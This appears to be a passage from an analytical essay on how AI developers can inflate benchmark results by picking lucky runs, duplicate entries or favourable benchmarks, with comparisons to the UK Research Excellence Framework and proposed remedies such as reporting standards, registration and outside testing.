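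Hays and colleagues study a related problem that fresh votes do not solve. A developer publicly enters several copies of a model and hopes that one of them ranks highly. Each copy receives its own votes, so each has a separate chance of being lucky. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 per cent.

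Hays and colleagues simulated this by treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. They added between one and five copies of each model and recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models rose by seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had met 30 times or fewer. The simulated votes followed Arena's statistical model exactly, so the gains came from having too few votes rather than from a fault in the method. The simulation shows how much copying could raise a model's rank, but it doesn't measure how often developers do it.

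Their solution is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. If a model then scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to match. For example, the two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B scored 1069 and 1052. If Cohere had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, that copy would have kept its 1069. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would have scored 1052. Cohere could only have guessed which copy to rank first, so on average its best score would have been no higher than if it had entered the model once.

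The method works less well when a developer has a reason to rank its models dishonestly. For example, a company that cares most about the separate ranking of open-weight models might put its open-weight model above a better closed one so that bad luck for the closed model could not lower the open-weight model's ranking. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring a developer's order once the votes clearly show which of its models is better.

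### Runs of a fixed benchmark

Scores on a fixed set of tasks also vary, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Vals AI's margins for Claude Fable 5.1, mentioned earlier, were much wider on some benchmarks than on others.

The amount of variation between runs depends on the number of tasks and on how many of them the model solves only some of the time. If it solves task i with probability p, that task adds p × (1 − p) to the variance of the number solved. Tasks that the model always or never solves add nothing. Suppose that a model has an even chance on a fifth of the tasks and is completely consistent on the rest:

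| Tasks in the benchmark | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Gain from publishing the best of ten runs | Standard deviation of a ten-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

With a single variant, averaging removes the gain from luck completely if the developer decides beforehand how many runs to make and counts all of them. The average is then as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging does not help if the developer makes twenty runs and averages the best ten. If the developer averages ten runs for each of several variants and publishes the highest average, the gain from luck is about a third as large as with single runs.

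Error bars do not remove the gain, because they do not account for how the developer chose the score. A 95 per cent margin should include the true score 95 times in 100. If a developer publishes the best of ten runs with the margin for a single run, that margin will include the true score about 78 times in 100. With the best of 27 runs, it will include the true score about 50 times in 100.

Error bars can still stop readers from making too much of a small lead, but only if the ranking takes them into account. Arena publishes error bars, but at the time of Hays and colleagues' study it did not allow ties, so two models whose error bars overlapped almost completely still got different ranks.

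Some margins also reflect variation between sets of tasks rather than between reruns of the same tasks. If a model solves 80 per cent of 200 tasks, a common formula gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points across different sets of 200 similar tasks. In the table above, rerunning the same 200 tasks gives a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. The figure for reruns is the one needed to estimate how much a developer could gain by repeating a test.

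The simplest remedy is to choose a variant using one set of runs and then publish the result of a new run, whatever it is. Even a single new run removes the bias from selecting a lucky score, although averaging several makes the published score more precise.

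## Surveys of release reports: which benchmarks and tasks appear

Publishing the result of a fresh run removes the luck from a score, but the developer still decides which benchmarks to report. Two studies from 2026 counted the benchmarks that developers reported in release documents. In both, the researchers were introducing their own benchmark and used the count to argue that developers neglect the skill it measures, so they had a reason to look for gaps.

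### Coding benchmarks in 39 releases

In *SLR-Eval*, Hamblin, Song and colleagues (2026) surveyed models that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI released between 21 October 2025 and 21 October 2026. They read each announcement, model card and system card (the cards are the developer's longer reports on a model's abilities and risks) and listed every public benchmark among the coding results. They excluded small and specialised models, minor updates and developers' internal tests, and counted different versions of a benchmark as one. Thirty-nine releases reported at least one public coding benchmark, and together they reported 26 different benchmarks.

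| Developers reporting the benchmark | Number of benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 3 | Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE |
| Five | 1 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Three | 4 | SWE-bench Multilingual, FrontierCode |
| Two | 4 | CursorBench, SWE-Marathon |
| One | 14 | SWE-bench Multimodal, SciCode |

Counting each benchmark once for every release that reported it gives 173 entries, or between four and five per release. The four most common benchmarks account for 88 of these entries. The 14 benchmarks that appeared in only one developer's releases make up more than half of all the benchmarks but account for only 29 entries, so reporting was less fragmented than their number suggests.

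Even a benchmark that all six developers used may not help a reader compare two particular models. SWE-bench Pro appeared in only 20 of the 39 releases, so both models have a score in 190 of the 741 possible pairs, or 26 per cent. It was already available when the survey period began, so its age doesn't explain the gaps. Terminal-Bench appeared in 34 releases, which covers 76 per cent of pairs. That figure overstates how many pairs can be compared, because the survey merged versions of the test. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, point out that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

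One developer reported SWE-bench Multimodal in eight releases, while the other five never reported it. The developer must have been OpenAI or Anthropic, since no other company had eight releases in the survey. A developer that reports the same test eight times probably isn't choosing it each time for a good result, though it may have first adopted the test because its models did well on it.

The survey probably understates how much developers leave out. It counted only releases with at least one public coding benchmark, so it excluded any model released without coding results. It also gave a score deep in a system card the same weight as one at the top of an announcement.

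The survey's main purpose was to find out what kind of work the benchmarks test. In 24 of the 26, a model receives a description of what some software should do and must write code that does it. None tests whether the model can tell if the description is sound, as the new benchmark in *SLR-Eval* does. Some kinds of work are missing from release tables because no benchmark for them was available, and developers can hardly be blamed for those omissions.

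### Long-context tests in four releases

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, looked for specific tests that developers might have left out of the official documents for four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Their list included seven families of long-context tests, which measure how well a model uses very long inputs. In Needle in a Haystack, for example, the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. The list also included seven tests of coding and of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and five tests of general ability.

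On 10 May 2026, the main results tables for four models included none of the 28 possible long-context entries (seven tests per model), compared with 20 of 28 for agent and coding tests and 12 of 20 for general tests. Four long-context results appeared elsewhere. DeepSeek reported one for its base model, an earlier stage of the product, and Zhipu reported three for a much smaller model that it had used to justify a design choice.

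The contrast between 0 and 20 depends partly on which tests the researchers chose. Every agent and coding test on the list appeared in at least two of the four main tables, so the list seems to consist of tests that were already popular with developers. Most of the long-context tests date from 2023 or 2024, and the audit did not count any outside the seven families. The audit also treated new editions inconsistently. It counted the latest version of TAU-bench, an agent test, which added two entries to the 20, but not the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest, which two of the developers had reported. The zero is therefore good evidence about these seven families but weak evidence about long-context testing in general.

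The researchers' own experiment suggests that the missing information could matter to users. They placed school mathematics problems in the middle or at the end of long texts and compared four models' accuracy. In texts of about 64,000 tokens (short chunks of text) made up of other, unanswered problems, accuracy was between 18 and 54 percentage points lower when the problem was in the middle. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, three models' accuracy differed by no more than 4 points between the two positions, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro's was 32 points lower in the middle.

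These figures are imprecise because each comes from only 50 problems. When the text around a problem contains other unanswered questions, a model may also fail to identify which one to answer, which is a different weakness from losing track of a long text. The study does not show that the developers knew about the problem. Some of the missing tests, including Needle in a Haystack, measure only whether a model can find information, so reporting them might not have revealed the problem.

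### Why a score might be missing

Agarwal and Jain compared Indian AI models with leading foreign ones using only published scores, and found that many scores were missing. They note that a score may be missing because the developer did not run the test, ran it but did not publish the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or has a model to which the test does not apply. They could not tell from the public record which of these reasons explained a missing score.

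Some omissions have a fairly obvious innocent explanation, which is that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that good models all score near the maximum. None of the four leading models in the comparison had a published score on MMLU or MATH-500, but their developers presumably had no poor results to hide. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6 per cent on MMLU and 98.6 per cent on MATH-500, yet only 11.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 per cent. SWE-bench Verified has also become saturated. *SLR-Eval* puts the top score on it at 79.2 per cent in December 2025 and 97 per cent by September 2026, and only 16 of the 39 releases reported a SWE-bench Verified score.

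Faulty tasks are another innocent reason for omitting benchmarks or tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7 per cent as having a major fault, such as missing instructions or a wrong answer key. The true share may be lower, because human reviewers who checked 56 of the major findings fully confirmed 73 per cent and at least partly confirmed 91 per cent. They also report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading, both of which the agent had independently flagged.

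Faults alone don't explain which benchmarks developers report, however. Working only from the task files, the auditor found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 4 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent for SWE-bench Pro, which more of the surveyed releases reported, and 27 per cent for a sample of Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in all four main tables that Zhang and colleagues examined. This pattern would be unexpected if developers mainly wanted to avoid faulty tasks.

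Faulty tasks probably matter more as a benchmark saturates. A model that fails half the tasks fails mostly because they are hard, so a few faulty ones make little difference. When a model fails only 3 per cent, faulty tasks could account for many of those failures, and a higher score may be weak evidence of greater ability.

Cost is a less convincing reason for large companies. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard for which running nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000, or about $500 per combination. Testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, cost $26,000. Such sums could deter a university group or a small company, but they are minor for a company that trains frontier models. Cost also doesn't explain why a developer would withhold a result it already had.

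Some tests are irrelevant to a model. Varya, an Indian system that generates video, has no scores on tests of video understanding because it was built for a different task.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues write that developers can publish scores only on the benchmarks where their models do well, but they rely on earlier papers for this and do not test it. Agarwal and Jain offer a possible example. In their comparison, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on SWE-bench Pro, with 79.2 per cent against 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no score for Claude Opus 5 on three other coding tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol had the best published result, and concluded that Anthropic does not publish scores on those tests.

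That conclusion seems too broad, at least for Terminal-Bench. Only five releases in the *SLR-Eval* survey lacked a Terminal-Bench score, so at least six of Anthropic's 11 releases must have had one. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also list Terminal-Bench among the results that Anthropic highlighted for Claude Fable 5. The disagreement may come from different versions of the test, or Anthropic may have left out the score only for Claude Opus 5. Either way, the developer did not necessarily withhold a score that researchers did not find.

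The possible reasons do lead to different predictions, which researchers could check:

| Reason for omission | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Developers drop the test at about the same time, including those whose models lead on it |
| Faulty tasks | The developer identifies the faults and drops the test for all its models, including those that did well |
| Cost | Expensive tests are missing most often, especially at small companies, and no private score exists |
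| Relevance | A whole category of tests is missing for a model that nobody sells for that use |
| Strategy | A developer drops a test when its model falls behind and reports it again when a later model leads |

Internal records would be better evidence, because they would show whether the developer ran the test and when it decided not to publish the result.

### Leaving out tasks within a benchmark

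A developer can also report a benchmark but leave out some of its tasks. Suppose 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified will not run on a developer's computers. The developer tests its model several times on the other 477 and publishes an average of 54.6 per cent, or about 260 solved tasks.

If the model failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 52.1 per cent (about 260 of 500 tasks). If it solved all 23, its score would be 56.7 per cent, 4.6 points higher.

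Leaving out a few tasks and saying so is a mild form of selection. The equivalent range for a university department that entered half its staff in 2014 was two stars, or half the scale, compared with less than a twentieth of the scale for the coding benchmark. Readers of the coding score also know exactly how many tasks are missing, whereas the official counts of eligible staff contained errors.

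It could still affect a ranking. The range is more than three times as wide as the gap between the first and fifth coding models in Amin's data. If a rival ran all 500 tasks and scored 54 per cent, we could not tell which model was better on the full benchmark. We could compare the two models on the 477 tasks alone if the rival had published its results task by task.

Where the true score lies in the range depends on why the tasks are missing. If a software conflict unrelated to their difficulty stopped them from running, the model would probably have solved about half of them, and 54.6 per cent is a fair estimate. If the developer dropped them after seeing the model fail them, the true score is the lower limit, 52.1 per cent.

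Removing faulty tasks can change scores by more than this. When Wang and colleagues excluded the tasks that their auditor had flagged, average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9 per cent and some models changed rank. Even if every model had failed all the excluded tasks, an increase of that size would require removing at least 45 of the 500 tasks. The auditor's more thorough method includes reading records of how models attempted each task. The researchers tested whether failed attempts accounted for the extra findings and concluded that they did not. A developer that used this method on its own model's failures would be tempted to find fault with those tasks, so it would be safer to settle the list of exclusions before testing the model.

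### A statistical test for selective reporting

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models do better on the benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. The researchers work at Epoch AI, a research group, and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study and is one of the developers it examines.

They first needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. Their method gives each model m a capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and predicts the model's score as:

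σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, differs between benchmarks and determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. The full dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, some from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources.

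To test for selective reporting, the researchers labeled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath. They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks with scores for the most models. The unreported benchmarks in their data include tests of story writing, geography and playing the video game Factorio.

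They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope. They repeated the procedure with different anchors and averaged the results.

Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals 0.22 years of progress, or about two and a half months. The paper gives a sixth of a year, which would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year it estimates for the period since April 2024, but it does not show the calculation. Both conversions are rough because each anchor sets a slightly different scale.

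To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times for each anchor. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22, which means a random division would produce such a gap about one time in five. The researchers therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically.

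This result is some evidence against a large and general bias, since we might expect a bigger gap if developers as a group reported only benchmarks that made their models look much better. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate bias. If the gaps from random shuffles follow a normal distribution, a p-value of 0.22 implies that the observed gap would have needed to be roughly 0.19 units (if the test counted gaps in both directions) or 0.26 units (if it counted only one) to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Those gaps are equivalent to four to six months of progress. In the paper's ranking, about 0.2 units separated the ten best models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was only 0.14 ahead of its predecessor o3. A bias too small for the test to detect could therefore change which developer appears to lead.

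The test is even less informative about individual developers, because a benchmark counts as reported for all of them if any one has reported it. Suppose developer A reports only benchmark X, on which its model does well, and developer B reports only benchmark Y for the same reason. Both have reported selectively, but the reported group would include A's poor score on Y and B's poor score on X. In the later survey of coding benchmarks, the 14 that only one developer reported would count as reported for the other five.

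Opposite results from different developers can also cancel out in an average. In the same paper, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a place-recognition test that none of the eight developers had reported. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers read these patterns as weak evidence that the two companies specialise in different skills. Google apparently did not report GeoBench even though its models did better than predicted on it, which also suggests that not every omission is strategic.

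The equation also cannot detect the effect of training models for the reported benchmarks if every developer does so and all their scores rise equally. Because the method estimates difficulty from the scores themselves, it would mostly treat those benchmarks as easier and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged.

A better test would treat each developer separately. For every release, researchers could list the benchmarks that the developer reported and those that only its rivals reported, then compare the model's lead over the same rivals on the two lists. A consistently larger lead on the developer's own list would suggest selection, although it could also arise because the developer reported tests of the skills it had worked on most. The scores would have to come from a third party, because developers do not publish the results they leave out.

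## Reruns and audits: what can be checked afterwards

Anyone with access to a released AI model can run it on a benchmark that its developer left out, but researchers whom a university left out of the REF never get a grade, because panels assess only what universities submit. This is probably the most important difference between the two systems, although outsiders repeat few of the tests behind published AI scores. A rerun also can't show how many runs or variants a developer tried before publishing a score.

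### What REF auditors check

REF auditors check the facts in a submission and leave the panels to judge the quality of the research. In 2014, according to REF 2014's *Audit and data verification*, they examined a sample of staff and impact case studies from each university's submission, compared submissions with other official data, and followed up queries from panels. If a university could not support a claim, the auditors could correct the submission, grade the item as unclassified or have the panel disregard it. The funding bodies could also penalise a university for serious errors. The sample did not include researchers whom a university had left out, because the rules let universities leave out anyone they chose.

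The REF 2021 rules gave auditors a reason to check omitted staff too. The *REF Director's report* (2023) describes a sample of 2,897 people from all 157 universities. If someone in the sample had an eligible contract but was not submitted, the university had to show that this person did not have significant responsibility for research. Only one query about the sample led to a change in the data. A separate comparison with HESA's staff records produced 122 queries, of which ten led to changes.

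These results make widespread misreporting unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about any one university. The sample averaged about 18 people per university. If a university had misclassified one person in twenty, a random sample of 18 would miss the problem about 40 per cent of the time. The auditors also judged each case by the university's own code of practice, so a university could have written criteria that happened to exclude its weaker researchers and passed the audit by following them.

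The panels' own queries were mostly about outputs. Almost half of these 1,040 output queries were about whether the listed author had contributed enough to the work. The queries led to 270 changes, mainly to fix problems such as corrupted or missing files. The auditors also found and removed 80 outputs that universities had already submitted in 2014. No outside auditor routinely checks AI developers' release tables in this way.

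The organisers of REF 2029, the next round, were still working on the full audit guidance in January 2026. They had already said that auditors might check whether an output belongs in the subject where a university submitted it, especially if the university had submitted it in more than two subjects. Auditors will remove any output that does not belong, and the missing output will count as unclassified. Because they will have no list of staff to check, auditors will concentrate even more on the work that universities chose.

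### Why omitted work has no panel grade

Even submitted outputs have no public grades of their own. According to *REF frequently asked questions* (2015), the REF 2014 team destroyed the scores for individual outputs after using them to produce the profiles, because it regarded the scores as personal data that it should not keep for longer than necessary. REF 2021 destroyed its scores for the same reason. For submissions with three or fewer staff, the REF 2014 team also withheld the separate profile for outputs, because readers might have worked out how individuals had done.

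Some researchers objected to the deletion of the scores given to individual outputs. Chris Chambers of Cardiff University, who studies how research is done, said it had made it harder to base the next REF on evidence (Research Professional News, *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs*). Without the scores, nobody can regrade a sample of outputs to see how often a second panel would agree with the first.

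Some research on the scores was still possible even though they were destroyed. A tender on the government's Contracts Finder site offered contractors individual REF scores in confidence to test automated methods of assessment. They were not allowed to identify anyone or pass the scores on. In July 2023 the REF website published an official analysis of how panels had scored outputs in 2021. Neither covered work that universities had left out.

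Grading the omitted work afterwards would be a huge task. At four outputs each, the roughly 45,000 people left out in 2014 would have up to 180,000 outputs, almost as many as the 191,000 that the panels graded. A new panel might also be stricter or more generous than the original. To check this, the new panel would have to regrade whole submissions and compare the resulting profiles with the published ones.

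Most of the papers that universities left out of the REF are public, and so are lists of the submitted ones. REF 2021 planned to publish its list in spring 2022. A researcher could take a department's publications from a database, remove those on the list, and compare how often other researchers cited the two groups, allowing for subject and year of publication. A paper might be missing only because its author had already supplied four better ones, so the fairest comparison would be with papers by authors whom the university did not enter at all. That comparison is possible for REF 2014, which published separate lists of staff and outputs. REF 2021's plans did not include a list of staff.

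Citations are an imperfect substitute for a panel's judgement. *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review of the use of metrics in research assessment, concluded that metrics were not robust enough to replace peer review. Citations are probably more informative about several hundred medical papers than about one history book. Universities may also have used citations to decide what to submit. If so, the omitted papers would have few citations partly because universities chose papers that way, and comparing citations would exaggerate the difference in quality between submitted and omitted papers.

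Universities may have better evidence in their own files. *REF outputs behind the scenes*, an account of Southampton's preparations for 2021, describes how staff collected internal review scores and a professor built a mathematical model to find the best submission the rules allowed. An omitted paper could therefore have an internal score but no panel grade. If universities published average internal scores, readers could see how well the averages for submitted work predicted the panels' grades.

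Applying the same correction to the omitted work would be risky, because a university that chooses papers by internal score will tend to submit those its reviewers overrated and omit those they underrated. If the panels graded the submitted papers below their internal scores, marking down the omitted papers by the same amount would make them look worse than they were.

### What reruns of AI models have found

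In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. Within days of o3's release the following April, Epoch AI tested it and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The case shows how hard it can be to interpret a rerun.

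TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) describes several differences between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of o3. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI may also have used better software around the model or more computing power. Its December chart had included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for o3 with less computing power. OpenAI's result may also have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

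The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems means solving 45. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 had failed all of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5 per cent. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the model and the setup, but outsiders can't separate the two without access to the December version. Epoch AI's result was a better guide for people using the released o3, but it does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong for the model OpenAI had tested.

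A rerun can also make a new model look better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In OpenAI's report on o3, the model tied with its predecessor o1 at 59 per cent on a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish between them. SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder version when OpenAI published its report, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

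The choice of setup can also change which of two companies appears to lead. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by ARC Prize. It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified the result. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize results the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

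GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore 21 points ahead of Claude when we compare their highest scores here, and almost 9 points behind on the standard setup. The second comparison is fairer in that both models had the same software, although a standard setup can suit one model better than another. The first is useful to someone who can use the adapted setup and wants to know what OpenAI's model can do. To find out which model is better with a setup made for it, someone would have to put similar effort into adapting one for Claude. A release table that gave only the 100 per cent would be accurate, but it would not show readers that the order could change with the setup.

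### How often outsiders check

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, including 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For 98 per cent of the MMLU-Pro results, the record lacked the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), the maximum answer length, or both. Both are basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test.

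Most of these gaps were in third-party records, because 383 of the 401 models had only third-party results on the benchmark. But in the 180 cases across the whole collection where a developer and a third party had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the third parties' records included 16.6 per cent of the required settings on average, and the developers' included none. A missing setting makes it harder to explain why two scores differ, but it doesn't make a score wrong, and some commercial models don't let users choose the temperature.

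Readers can rarely compare two scores, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark in the collection. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the collection is incomplete. For example, it lists only OpenAI as a source for GPT-5's FrontierMath result, even though Epoch AI runs that benchmark and publishes its own results.

Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5 per cent threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where they could compare scores from several organisations on the same measure. Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the threshold means five percentage points, the scores from two runs of the same model would differ by more than that about 39 per cent of the time on the 30-task benchmark in the earlier example, but almost never on the 500-task one. Chance can't explain the widest gaps, such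 as the one between Llama 3.2's MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9 per cent from one organisation and 61.8 per cent from another. However, the name Llama 3.2 covers models of several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

Developers' own reports seldom include outside tests. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found third-party evaluation in eight. Developers had rerun rival models under a single setup in eight reports, and had copied at least some of their rivals' scores from elsewhere in 22. Language models coded the reports and no person checked the coding, so the counts may be slightly off. The sample came from models whose documentation linked to a paper, and less well-documented models may have had even less outside testing. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its report appears, however, so the count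 of reports with third-party evaluation understates how many models eventually get an independent check.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon trying to reconcile two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The reports had used different software around the model, and the official version of that software had since changed. The researchers could not decide which score to cite. They then examined eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found that none gave the cost of running a model or fully specified the software environment. Only one person scored the papers, but these two findings required less judgement than most of the others.

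### What a rerun can't recover

Suppose a developer publishes a score 2.3 points above the average of many reruns, on a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Publishing the best of ten runs would produce a gain of about this size on average. But a developer that ran the test only once would get a score at least this high about 6 per cent of the time, so a single gap of this size is weak evidence of selection. If the same developer's scores were this far above the reruns on 20 benchmarks, luck would be a very poor explanation, but the developer might have had a better setup rather than selected its best runs.

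Testing many variants is harder to detect, because any real lead the best variant has will reappear in every rerun. Outsiders also can't run the variants the developer rejected.

Released models can disappear too. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that companies sometimes change the model behind a name without telling users, so two people who test the "same" model six months apart may get different results for that reason alone. Companies also retire old versions. These problems affect models available only through a company's own service, whereas anyone who has kept the files of an open-weight model can rerun it years later.

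Some tests are also unavailable. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies based safety decisions on internal testing, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Companies rarely share such tests, so outsiders can't repeat them or tell which results a company left out.

An outside body can keep a test private and run it on everyone's models, but readers then have to trust that body. Epoch AI disclosed only around the time of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems and had access to many of them and their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to verify this.

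A public test carries the opposite risk, that its questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorised answers to questions it could not have worked out. Rerunning the same test does not detect this, because the model will reproduce those answers again, and the close match may make the original score look more reliable than it is. New questions of the same kind would be a better check.

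A rerun also repeats any faults in the test. The automated audit by Wang and colleagues flagged major faults in 42 per cent of the tasks in safety benchmarks, compared with 13 per cent in mathematics benchmarks. But if the faults are corrected, models tested before and after the changes have not taken quite the same test. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, for example, proposed changes to 22 of its tasks.

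Cost and delay limit how much checking happens in time to be useful. At the $26,000 mentioned earlier for one test on ARC-AGI-3, averaging ten runs would cost about $260,000. Amin reports a lag of weeks or months, so many customers have decided before independent results arrive. For o3 the delay was nearly four months, almost all of it because OpenAI announced a score before outsiders could use the model.

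### Reporting standards, registration and outside testing

Several remedies could provide some of the information that reruns can't. The table compares what each would tell readers if developers followed it honestly.

| What readers want to know | Rerun by outsiders | Reporting standard | Registration before testing | Fixed set of tests run by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark the developer omitted | Yes, if they can get the test | No | No | Yes, if it is in the set |
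| Setup behind a score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of runs before publication | No | Yes, if the standard asks | Only if the developer has not already tried the test | Yes, for the outsiders' own runs |
| Number of variants tried | No | Yes, if the standard asks | Only if the developer registers every variant | Only those it sends for testing |
| Whether the model has seen the test | No | Only if the developer knows | No | Less of a concern if the tasks stay secret |

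In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out STREAM, a detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it report the exact version they tested, the safeguards in place, how they prompted the model, the number of runs, and representative statistics such as the mean or maximum score. Readers who know the number of runs could correct a best-of-ten score for luck.

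STREAM's checklist has no question about variants that a developer tested and rejected. Because STREAM is a standard for reporting, a developer can also meet it with a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to repeat a result even from a very detailed report, because the model, the test or the surrounding software may be private.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including describing in full how the developer got the model to perform its best. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so others were probably worse. Because all three came out before STREAM, the comparison shows what developers chose to report without a standard. Later reports would be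 a better test of whether having one helps.

Under the STREAM standard, when publishing a detail would be dangerous, a developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report. This arrangement could be extended to private attempts. A developer could show the body its testing records, and the body could publish only the number of runs and variants. This would be the closest thing in AI to a REF audit, but it would work only if the records were complete, since an auditor would struggle to find tests that a developer had never logged.

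The US standards agency NIST is preparing broader guidance on how to choose automated benchmarks for language models, run them and report the results. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, and Reuel and colleagues were still citing that version in June. The guidance could make setups and margins of error easier to compare across companies, but it is voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide its failed attempts can ignore it.

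Registration means that, before testing, a developer records its planned benchmarks, model version, setup and number of runs, and then reports every result. The *Evaluation Cards* system has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for every benchmark. The system is new and takes most of its data from existing sources, so it may have missed some plans. Still, registration seems uncommon.

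The REF's codes of practice work in a similar way. A university sets out in advance how it will make its choices, and auditors can later check whether it did what it said. The weakness is that a university can write a code that suits itself, and an AI developer could likewise write a plan that suited its own model.

A more serious problem is that a developer can privately run a public benchmark before registering anything. If the developer in the earlier example ran all 20 benchmarks, registered the eight most favourable and then reran those eight, it would keep most of its 2.8-point lead. Registration is much more effective when the developer can't see the tasks until it has committed to a plan.

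An outside body could go further by choosing the benchmarks itself, running every new model on them with the same setup and publishing all the scores. At the average cost mentioned earlier, about $500 per model per benchmark, running eight benchmarks would cost an affordable $4,000 or so per model, although adding ARC-AGI-3 could raise this to about $30,000.

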